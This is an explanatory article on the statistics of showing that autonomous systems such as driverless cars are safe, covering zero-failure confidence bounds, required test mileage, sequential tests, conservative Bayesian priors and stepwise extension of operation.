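# Building safety evidence for autonomous systems that cannot be fully tested before use

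## Why one large test before use is often impossible

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a delegated task without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, uncrewed undersea vehicles, and software agents that work through a task on a computer without anyone approving each step. Before such a system goes into use, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. For most machines, the evidence for that judgement comes from tests. For many autonomous systems, no feasible test can supply enough evidence, so it has to build up over time, much of it after use has begun.

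Definitions of autonomy vary. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, apply the word to anything that makes decisions from information about its environment within the constraints of a specific task. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, use a stricter definition, under which the system must run its own loop of observing, building a picture of the situation, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. Both papers come from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government on security. Anti-lock brakes have some autonomy, since they decide when to pump by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold, but Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, see no new problem in testing them. Testing gets harder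 as the number of inputs grows and the processing between input and action becomes more complex.

### How safety is ordinarily shown

Engineers usually work in a fixed order. They first write requirements, which state what the system must do and in what conditions. Developmental tests then check whether the parts, and later the whole system, meet those requirements. Finally, an operational test checks how the complete system performs with its real users in realistic conditions, before anyone decides whether to put it into use.

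American law requires this order for major weapons programmes. The U.S. Code, in *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". A major programme may not go past low-rate initial production until it has completed its first such test, according to PolicyRisk's statute summary, *Title 10, Armed Forces*. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016) says the report covers whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the item is effective, suitable and survivable in combat.

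The final test can be fairly small because it builds on other knowledge, including engineering theory and earlier tests. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a bridge, whose designers know before construction how much load it will carry, so testing only has to confirm that the builders followed the design. They also note that testers usually try an air-superiority fighter in a handful of set-ups (one against one, two against two, two against four). Developmental tests have already established how the aircraft performs across its range, so testers don't need a thousand scenarios.

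A single test before use also relies on the human operator. A rifle's safety certificate covers whether it will explode in the user's face and whether it fires where the user points it. It does not cover the chance that a soldier will shoot at friendly forces, because armies manage that risk by screening and training soldiers. Armies do not test soldiers in every situation either. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, point out that an 18-year-old who walks on asphalt can be expected to manage sand and snow, since people have a general method of walking, but a machine's success on asphalt does not support the same inference. Similarly, a short driving test suffices for people because long experience has shown how human judgement matures, and licensing authorities also require a minimum age and supervised instruction. Nobody has comparable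 experience of how the judgement of driving software matures.

Autonomy makes testing harder in two ways. No theory yet predicts what a system will do from its algorithms and training data, and the design now has to secure behaviour that once depended on human training and common sense. Test plans therefore need a new kind of requirement, of the form "the system must never do this". Showing that a marksman can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres takes one marksman and one target, but showing that a system will never do something takes far more. In practice, testers have to settle for reasonable confidence that the behaviour is extremely rare.

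Suppose a city approves a driverless taxi for certain districts, in daylight and dry weather. The taxi's operational domain (writers on cars say "operational design domain") is the set of places, conditions and tasks it is approved for, together with how often each condition occurs. A demand is one occasion on which the taxi must act correctly, such as a trip or a single left turn across traffic. The failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per demand, mile or hour. The benchmark rate is the failure rate of whatever the taxi would replace, here human drivers on the same streets. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the taxi is safe enough for this use in this environment.

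### Where the sequence breaks down

The failures that matter most may be too rare for a test to catch. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who simulates 10 billion miles using 100 million miles of recorded road data, then drives 10 million miles on real roads, without any problems, to check the simulation. If rare events arrive independently and at a constant rate, a kind of event that occurs once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the recorded data and about a 90% chance of never appearing in the road tests.

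One such gap might be tolerable, but there will be many kinds of rare event. If there were 50 kinds, a number chosen only for illustration, about 18 would be missing from the data, and the cars would encounter one of those 18 roughly once every 5.5 million miles. If just one in 18 of these encounters killed somebody, these events alone would cause a death every 100 million miles. The simulator helps only with events that somebody has recorded or thought to put in. Koopman and Wagner, drawing on work at the RAND Corporation, estimate that driving until the rare events occur would likely take billions of miles.

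This problem predates autonomous systems. Sparrow and colleagues note that the US military deploys weapons containing explosives once analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, although no test could establish such a figure statistically. Those analysts can rely on well-developed physics and chemistry, but analysts of large neural networks have nothing comparable.

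There are also too many different situations to test. Tate and Sparrow compare the problem with testing a car tyre. Testers cannot try a tyre on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve, so they pick a few well-chosen combinations and use statistics to fill in the rest. This technique, called design of experiments, works when testers know which factors matter, those factors are few, and performance changes smoothly between the tested points except where testers already know it will change abruptly. Autonomous systems will generally not meet all these conditions. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of an image classifier whose training pictures of cats all showed house cats or tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though a person would easily place a cougar between the two.

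The number of combinations to test quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty conditions with five settings each give about 95 trillion combinations. That figure leaves out the contents of the system's memory, its mission context and the courses of action open to it, all of which Sparrow and colleagues include. Humans who share the task multiply the possibilities again.

A random sample of situations can give an estimate of the failure rate however many kinds of situation exist, just as a poll can predict an election without interviewing every voter. But the sample has to follow the proportions in which situations will occur in use, and Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems those proportions are likely to be unknown, even where no enemy is trying to create new situations. Their argument is strongest for weapons and weaker for a taxi that works the same streets every day. The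 taxi's test miles can be a decent sample of its future, provided that the developer does not pick easy miles and avoid the risky parts of the operational domain. Even then, the rate of rare failures is hard to estimate from a sample.

Some realistic tests would endanger the people they are meant to protect. Porter and colleagues use the example of a robot that fully replaces a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose the patient, plan the operation and carry it out, and an error at any step could kill the patient. Testing it on live patients before anyone knows that it works would be unacceptable. Simulation is a poor substitute because blood vessels, the layout of brain functions and the forms diseases take all vary between patients. Small errors in how a simulator models contact between tissue and instrument could also make the difference between a successful operation and a fatal one.

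In other cases a realistic test would be acceptable, but testers cannot get what they need for it. American fighters train against American F-22s and F-35s standing in for enemy stealth aircraft, because no squadron of the real ones is available. Human pilots can pretend that these aircraft are enemies. If an autonomous fighter in the same exercise takes no offensive action against the F-35s, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly identified them as friendly. Testers cannot tell which by watching it, so they cannot say whether the result applies to a real battle. Porter and colleagues suggest building systems in which testers can change the label that the perception software passes on, so that the rest of the system treats the F-35 as an enemy. They consider this imperfect but better than nothing.

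The software may also change during the months that a test takes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a move from the traditional "waterfall", in which each stage of testing follows the last, to continuous testing throughout a system's life, and it considers updates that arrive weekly or even daily. A year-long road test with weekly updates would yield one week of evidence about each of 52 versions. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a road test among the threats to its validity, and they expect that repeating the full collection of evidence before every update would cost too much, even for a developer who had managed it once.

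Retraining makes earlier test results harder to reuse than they are for ordinary software. Tate and Sparrow observe that a learned component retrained on different data will perform differently, even if its code is unchanged. Miles driven by an earlier version still have some value as evidence, since successive versions may be much alike. But someone has to argue that they are alike, because the earlier test alone no longer settles whether the new version is safe.

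Removing one of these obstacles leaves the others in place. A developer who froze the software for five years would still face rare events, and a perfectly safe test track would still reproduce only a few of the situations found on the road. The underlying trade-off is between coverage and accuracy. According to the Department of Defense, test methods that cover many circumstances do so by simplifying, while the most accurate methods, including operational tests, are expensive, slow and unable to cover many circumstances.

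### The circle between use and evidence

If testing cannot settle the failure rate, use at scale eventually will, because a large fleet encounters the rare events. Koopman and Wagner recognize that this is circular, since "the only way to resolve uncertainty is to deploy", yet the uncertainty is itself the reason not to allow deployment. The developer may sincerely expect the cars to be safe, and every test result may support that expectation. But the error bars are so wide that, although the best estimate is acceptable, the data do not rule out failure rates that nobody would accept.

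The problem is fully circular only if the decision is all or nothing, high confidence must come before the first real use, and statistics from operation are the only evidence that counts. Traditional safety engineers do make something like the first two assumptions, since they expect the first unit off the production line to be safe enough for the whole production run. Koopman and Wagner would relax the demand for high confidence and allow deployment on a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, as long as the developer then watches operation closely and corrects problems before crashes accumulate. But the people who share the road with the cars never agreed to this lower standard. A small pilot puts fewer of them at risk but does not remove the problem, because someone must still decide beforehand that the system is expected to be safe enough for the pilot.

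How much evidence the decision needs depends on the claim. To show that a system is safe, evaluators compare its failure rate with a fixed limit, such as the one in a million for explosives. To show that it is safer than what it replaces, they compare its failure rate with a benchmark rate, which is also uncertain and has to be estimated. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other. A robot surgeon could injure fewer patients than the average human surgeon and still injure more than a hospital should tolerate, while a new automatic system could meet a strict limit and still be less safe than the excellent one it replaces.

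The usual criterion for self-driving cars is that they be safer than a human driver, which Koopman and Wagner call "positive risk balance". A national average of deaths per mile is a poor benchmark if the cars drive only on selected streets. The result also depends on whether the comparison includes drunk drivers and whether it counts injuries as well as deaths. An overall improvement can also hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. A developer who chooses the benchmark after seeing the data can make the comparison much easier to pass.

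Developers can accumulate several kinds of evidence in place of one decisive test. Before use, engineers can analyse the requirements, prove properties of parts of the design mathematically, run simulations, and test first components and then complete systems on closed tracks and in exercises. Tate and Sparrow would keep the whole test history, including how failures appeared and disappeared as the design improved. A runtime monitor, which is a simpler, separately checked component that can overrule the main system, can limit the effects of an undiscovered fault. Use can begin with low-risk tasks under supervision, while the system records what it would have done in situations where it may not yet act. Further evidence comes from records of failure-free operation, crashes and near misses in the field, for both the current system and earlier versions, and from the developer's engineering discipline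 and safety culture. The Department of Defense holds that no single method can produce sufficient evidence, and asks test engineers to combine the results of different methods into one argument, as a safety case does.

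## What failure-free operation can prove on its own

The simplest operational evidence is the number of demands the system has met without failing. If an assessor has only this count, and knows nothing about the design, the simulations or earlier versions, the count supports one kind of claim, an upper confidence bound. This is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence.

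### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier demands, its chance of meeting n demands in a row safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 demands, a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 and a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A system with a higher p would have an even smaller chance. So if testers see 3,000 safe demands in a row, either p is below about 0.001 or the run had at most a one-in-20 chance of happening. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that p is no higher than 0.001.

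For any other p, taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n safe demands give a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7.

For cars, each mile can count as a demand. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. The hypothetical developer in the previous section, who drove 10 million trouble-free miles, could claim with the same confidence only that the cars cause fewer than about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

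*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence here means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the same failure-free record. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior (a stated degree of belief about the failure rate before the new evidence), which the next section covers.

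A good system can easily fail this test. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Cars twice as safe have a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe have only a 74% chance.

Evidence that includes a failure can still support the same claim, but testers need more of it. The 3 in 3/p becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. To show that p is at most 0.001, testers need about 4,700 demands with one failure, or 6,300 with two. For traffic deaths, the totals are about 435 million and 578 million miles. If testing stops at 275 million miles, one death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 1.09 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 2.3. These figures assume that the developer does not change the system after a failure. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal failure would probably force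 a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

### How many miles a car would need

In *Driving to safety*, RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than a benchmark. They also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. To convert miles into years, they assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. No known fleet was that large at the time. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

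| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | To estimate the rate to within 20% | To show that the cars are safer, if they are in fact 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles, or 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years | 11 billion miles, or 500 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles, or 2 months | 125 million miles, or 5.7 years | 161 million miles, or 7.3 years |
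| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles, or 1 month | 51 million miles, or 2.3 years | 65 million miles, or 3 years |

The required distance rises from 275 million miles to 11 billion because of random variation. The zero-failure test only has to distinguish three expected deaths from none, while detecting a 20% improvement requires comparing two similar numbers. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99, but a count that averages 99 will often be ten or so higher or lower by chance. The gap of 25 deaths is just wide enough to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, that chance falls to 50%.

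Smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate, because the gap grows in proportion to the miles while the random variation grows only with their square root. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or almost 10,000 years for their fleet.

Large improvements are much easier to show. Cars ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a 92% chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death, which is enough to show that they beat the human rate. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, makes this point but adds that the first self-driving cars will not be that safe. It also objects to commentators who cite Kalra and Paddock's RAND study as proof that nobody can test self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock claim only that test-driving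 alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and they call for simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies alongside it.

Their figures are also optimistic because they assume the human fatality rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and comparing against an uncertain rate requires even more miles.

Crashes are frequent enough for a test fleet to measure. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and been in 11 crashes. Another research team compared this record with human driving and found signs that the cars had fewer crashes that caused only property damage, but the team could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. A developer who can show a low crash rate still has to argue that deaths fall along with crashes.

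The required 275 million miles is a lot for a test fleet, but American drivers together cover that distance in less than an hour. Kalra's (2017) testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, put their total at nearly 8 billion miles a day. She expected that safety could readily be shown once many people used the cars. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well past 100 cars, and a later section examines their record.

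### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic long before self-driving cars existed, and with much stricter limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit averages ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see a failure. The wait would be about 11,400 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000.

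A single failure would still give the tester only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, therefore designed a test with a 5% risk of rejecting a good system and a 1% risk of accepting one that fails ten times as often. The test has to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system. They say testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

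They also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

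Engineers can also have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would. Engineers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but for a life-critical system, this takes as long as the original test.

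Systems that rarely have to act can be tested in much less time. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. A reactor protection system, which shuts the plant down in an emergency, is closer to this case. Showing that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe demands, which testers may be able to simulate. The paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends such statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while accepting that the method can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testers can't save time this way with a car or an aircraft, because its software acts many times a second in situations that take real time to unfold. Someone also has to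 judge whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

### Stopping at a favourable moment

3/p holds if the testers set the number of demands before they start. If they keep checking and stop when the results look good, a bad system gets several chances to pass.

Suppose a system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the developer must show that it fails no more often than that. The system has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 demands without failure. If it fails once, the developer extends the test to 4,700 demands and applies the one-failure bound. If it fails twice, the developer extends the test to 6,300. Each calculation is correct for a test planned at that length, but allowing all three gives the system about a 9.4% chance of passing, almost twice the intended 5%. Allowing up to five failures in this way raises the chance to about 13%. If the developer could keep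 extending the test indefinitely, the system would be certain to pass eventually.

Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because the same system will eventually complete 3,000 safe demands in a row, after about 19,000 demands on average. "No failures in the last 3,000 demands" is therefore weak evidence if the developer chose when to start counting.

Looking at the data during a test does no harm in itself. If the plan sets the test at 3,000 demands and rejects the system after any failure, the testers can look every day, because the system gets no second chance whatever they see. They can also include second chances in the plan. To allow passes with zero, one or two failures while keeping the total risk below 5%, they can divide the 5% into three equal parts. The system then passes after about 4,100 demands with no failures, 6,050 with one or 7,750 with two. Butler and Finelli's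 tests, which end at a preset number of failures, are valid for the same reason: their error rates are calculated from the rule that actually ends the test.

A sequential test lets the testers decide after every demand whether to stop. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares an acceptable failure rate with an unacceptable one. After each demand, the testers calculate how many times more likely the record is under one rate than under the other, and they stop when this ratio crosses a limit set beforehand.

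With an acceptable failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000 and a risk of about 5% for each kind of error, the system passes after about 3,270 demands without a failure. Each failure adds roughly 2,560 demands to that requirement, and a second failure within about the first 1,840 demands ends the test with a rejection. The pass and reject limits already allow for continuous monitoring, so testers can watch the results as they arrive, but they cannot change the two rates or the limits partway through.

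### What the bound assumes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the test conditions match real use, that the testers notice every failure, and that one demand does not affect another. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a clean record can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

If the system changes, the demands it handled safely before the change are evidence about a different system. Three thousand safe demands spread evenly over ten versions give the latest version only 300, which supports a bound of one failure in 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall accident rate for cars may still stay roughly constant across versions if a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same while the learned driving software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes the situations that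 the safety subsystem has to handle. A later section covers how much evidence can carry over from one version to the next.

Unrepresentative test conditions can hide a failure. A taxi might fail on one in every 100 left turns across traffic and never fail otherwise. If such turns make up 10% of its demands in service, it fails on one demand in 1,000. If they make up only 1% of the test, the taxi has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 demands without failure, compared with 5% if the test matched service. Adding more demands of other kinds would not make up for the missing turns.

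Missed failures weaken the bound in proportion. If observers catch only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently safe demands support a bound of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Comparisons with human drivers can also err in the other direction, because people do not report all their crashes. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and estimate the total at 382. An operator who counted every crash, however minor, and compared that count with the reported rate would make autonomous cars look worse than they are.

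Independence is the hardest assumption to check. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why failures cluster. A car may enter conditions that cause one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt the software's memory and make the next one more likely. Besides the overall failure probability, the paper's model includes the chance that a demand fails when the previous one did. If that chance is 90%, failures come in bursts of ten on average. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 then starts a new burst about once in 10,000 demands, so it has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 demands without failure. Testers would need about 30,000 failure-free demands to reach the usual 95% confidence.

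In practice, nobody knows how strongly the demands are linked. Salako and Zhao handle this uncertainty with conservative Bayesian inference, which derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with a few stated beliefs. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that the system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As safe demands accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls. An extremely long record without failures could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the test is too easy or that the monitor misses failures. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, they warn that assuming independence can make such assessments "extremely optimistic".

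The fall in confidence depends on the assessor's initial doubts and on a method that always assumes the worst case, so the result does not mean that safe operation is bad news in general. If the system may be free of faults, confidence does not fall, but it levels off below certainty. For example, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the system has no faults, and a 10% suspicion that its demands are positively linked, cannot exceed about 87.5% confidence, however long the system runs without failure.

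In some of Salako and Zhao's cases, a few isolated failures support more confidence than no failures would, because they show that the test can produce and detect failures and that these do not come in bursts. Each failure still adds a great deal to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more. An assessor needs other evidence to raise confidence above the limit that operation alone can support. For example, testers could plant known faults and check that the monitor catches them, or compare the test demands with those the system meets in service.

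## Combining prior knowledge with safe operation

To estimate how likely a system is to keep working, an assessor has to start with a prior belief about its failure rate and revise it as the system handles more demands safely. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an assessor who starts with almost no prior belief can expect, after a long safe period, only about an even chance of another safe period of the same length.

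One way to represent ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of handling n demands in a row safely is (1 − x)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) under this prior. Likewise, the average chance of handling n + m demands safely is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that a system that has handled n demands safely will also handle the next m safely, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n and n is large, this is close to one half.

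After 3,000 safe demands, the assessor can be 95% sure of only about 158 more. Littlewood and Strigini count hours instead of demands, and give the chance of t further safe hours after t₀ safe hours as t₀/(t₀ + t). An assessor who knows nothing else and wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion safe hours, or about 114,000 years.

The uniform prior is an odd way to represent ignorance, because before any test it gives a system only one chance in 1,000 of having a failure probability below 0.001. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their version is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor who has actual prior beliefs about the system. This assessor sees it run safely for 1,000 hours and wants a 50% chance that it will run for another million. In one of their examples, the assessor had to give the system a 46% chance of lasting a million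 hours before the test, which then raised that to 50%. High confidence after a modest test has to come mostly from other evidence, such as verification and simulation, which the next section covers.

### Updating a belief

Assessors use Bayes' theorem to revise their beliefs about a system's failure rate. They multiply the prior probability of each possible rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the observed record, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

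Suppose a taxi fails on either one demand in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and the assessor is 80% confident of the lower rate. The probability of completing 1,000 demands without failure is 0.905 at the lower rate and 0.368 at the higher rate. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.724 and 0.074. After 1,000 safe demands, the probability of the lower rate is therefore 0.724/(0.724 + 0.074), or about 91%. This record is about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate, so the odds favoring that rate rise from 4 to 1 to almost 10 to 1.

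A real taxi could have any failure rate, so the full calculation needs a prior probability for every possible rate. Few assessors can defend that much detail, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as that they are 80% confident, based on how similar projects turned out, that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000. A common shortcut is to pick a standard curve that fits the statement and keeps the algebra easy.

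Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions. These do little harm when there is enough data to outweigh the prior, but when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the curve's shape.

The effect can be large with an exponential curve. If the curve puts 80% of its probability on rates up to one in 10,000, it leaves only 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, for rates above one in 1,000. By choosing this curve, an assessor who was only 80% sure of the lower limit becomes almost certain that the system meets a limit of one in 1,000, before it has faced any demands.

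### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then chooses, among the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and the system must meet a looser limit p. The system then handles n demands without a failure. The least favourable prior is the distribution over the failure probability that fits the assessor's stated belief and gives the lowest final confidence that the system meets p.

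The opponent has to put a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. All these rates meet the limit, so the opponent picks the one that the safe record supports least, which is ε itself. The remaining 1 − θ has to go above ε. Putting any of it between ε and p would help the assessor, since those rates also meet the limit. The opponent therefore puts it all just above p. A system there breaks the limit, but it has a better chance of passing the test than any system with a higher failure rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the data and the stated belief allow:

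θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, this reaches 95% after about 1,730 safe demands. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has an 84% chance of completing that many demands without failing, and one that fails on one in 1,000 has an 18% chance. Weighting these chances by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.673 and 0.035, and 0.673 is 95% of the total.

Without the prior, the zero-failure bound required about 3,000 safe demands. The two 95% figures mean different things, as the previous section explained, but Zhao and colleagues compare them because people base decisions on both. The reduction in required demands shrinks quickly as θ falls.

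| Prior confidence that the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000 | Safe demands needed for 95% confidence that it fails on at most one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 60% | 2,820 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor with less than about 56% prior confidence needs more safe demands than the classical bound requires. At 95%, the assessor needs no test, so the safety claim depends entirely on whether the prior is right.

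This assessor also can never support a limit stricter than ε. Ten million safe demands would not justify a claim of one failure in 20,000, because the stated belief is compatible with a prior that gives zero probability to any rate below one in 10,000, and no amount of data can raise a probability that starts at zero. To make the stricter claim, an assessor also has to state and defend some belief about those lower rates.

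The least favourable prior also depends on the question. In an example from a workshop talk by Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the doubt. If the assessor then sees 1,000 safe missions, the average falls to about one in 6.8 million, because a system with a one in 100 chance of a mishap would almost certainly have had one by then. But the worse rate might instead be near one in 1,000, and a system with that rate would survive 1,000 missions fairly often. The average after the missions would then be about one in 25,000, more than 250 times higher.

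Zhao and colleagues warn that when an assessor reuses the worst case for one question to answer another, any error makes the answer too optimistic. Strigini suggests limiting the doubt with a weaker "backup" claim, in case the main one is wrong. Safety analyses often contain unused facts that would support one. If those facts supported a rate of one in 10,000, the average before any missions would be about one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

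Poor records can cause a similar mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor who tries to use the count conservatively can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

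### Miles for a driverless car

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to the RAND study's benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, using a hypothetical developer who aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developer has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, while the classical test requires 275 million. The 100-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined would take about three years to drive 69 million miles, 12.5 years to drive 275 million, and almost 22 years to drive 476 million.

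These savings depend heavily on a record without deaths. The model includes a floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since even a car with perfect software can have a tyre fail on a highway. After a death, the opponent moves the assessor's 90% belief down to this floor, where the death counts very heavily against it because a nearly perfect car would almost never have killed anyone so early. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million.

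Much of that increase comes from the very low floor. Raising the floor to one death in 10¹² miles would cut the 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. A developer with additional evidence that such tiny rates are unrealistic would need fewer extra miles after a death.

The method is more practical where the limit is less strict. For vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural settings, Zhao and colleagues consider a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a limit of one in 1,000. These match the figures in the table above if each mile counts as one demand, so an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs only 830 safe miles.

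### Extending operation a step at a time

Even 69 million miles is more than most developers could drive before opening a service. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer claims only that the fleet will probably have no mishap during a limited further period, such as the next year. If that period passes safely, the longer record can justify another such claim.

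A limited claim fits the decision being made, which is whether to allow the next stage of operation, and it needs less evidence. A car that fails on average once in a million miles may be unacceptable for a large fleet, but it has a 99% chance of covering the next 10,000 miles safely.

In its simplest form, the method starts from a probability P that the self-driving functions contain no fault that could cause a mishap. If they do contain one, the assessor claims to know nothing about how often it will show. Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period safely. The chance that the system will now get through a further period k times as long is then:

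[P + (1 − P)yᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)y]

The assessor uses the value of y that makes this chance smallest. If y is near 0, a fault would almost certainly have appeared already, so a safe record removes most of the doubt. If y is near 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't appear for a while longer. The dangerous faults are between these extremes, rare enough not to have appeared so far but frequent enough to cause trouble in the next period.

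The table shows how large P has to be for each further period, measured as a multiple of the safe past.

| Further period, as a multiple of the safe past | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

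In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, an assessor with no prior knowledge who sees a system run without failure for some period can give it only an even chance of running without failure for another period of the same length. To raise that chance to 95%, the assessor would need to have been 82% confident beforehand that the system had no dangerous faults.

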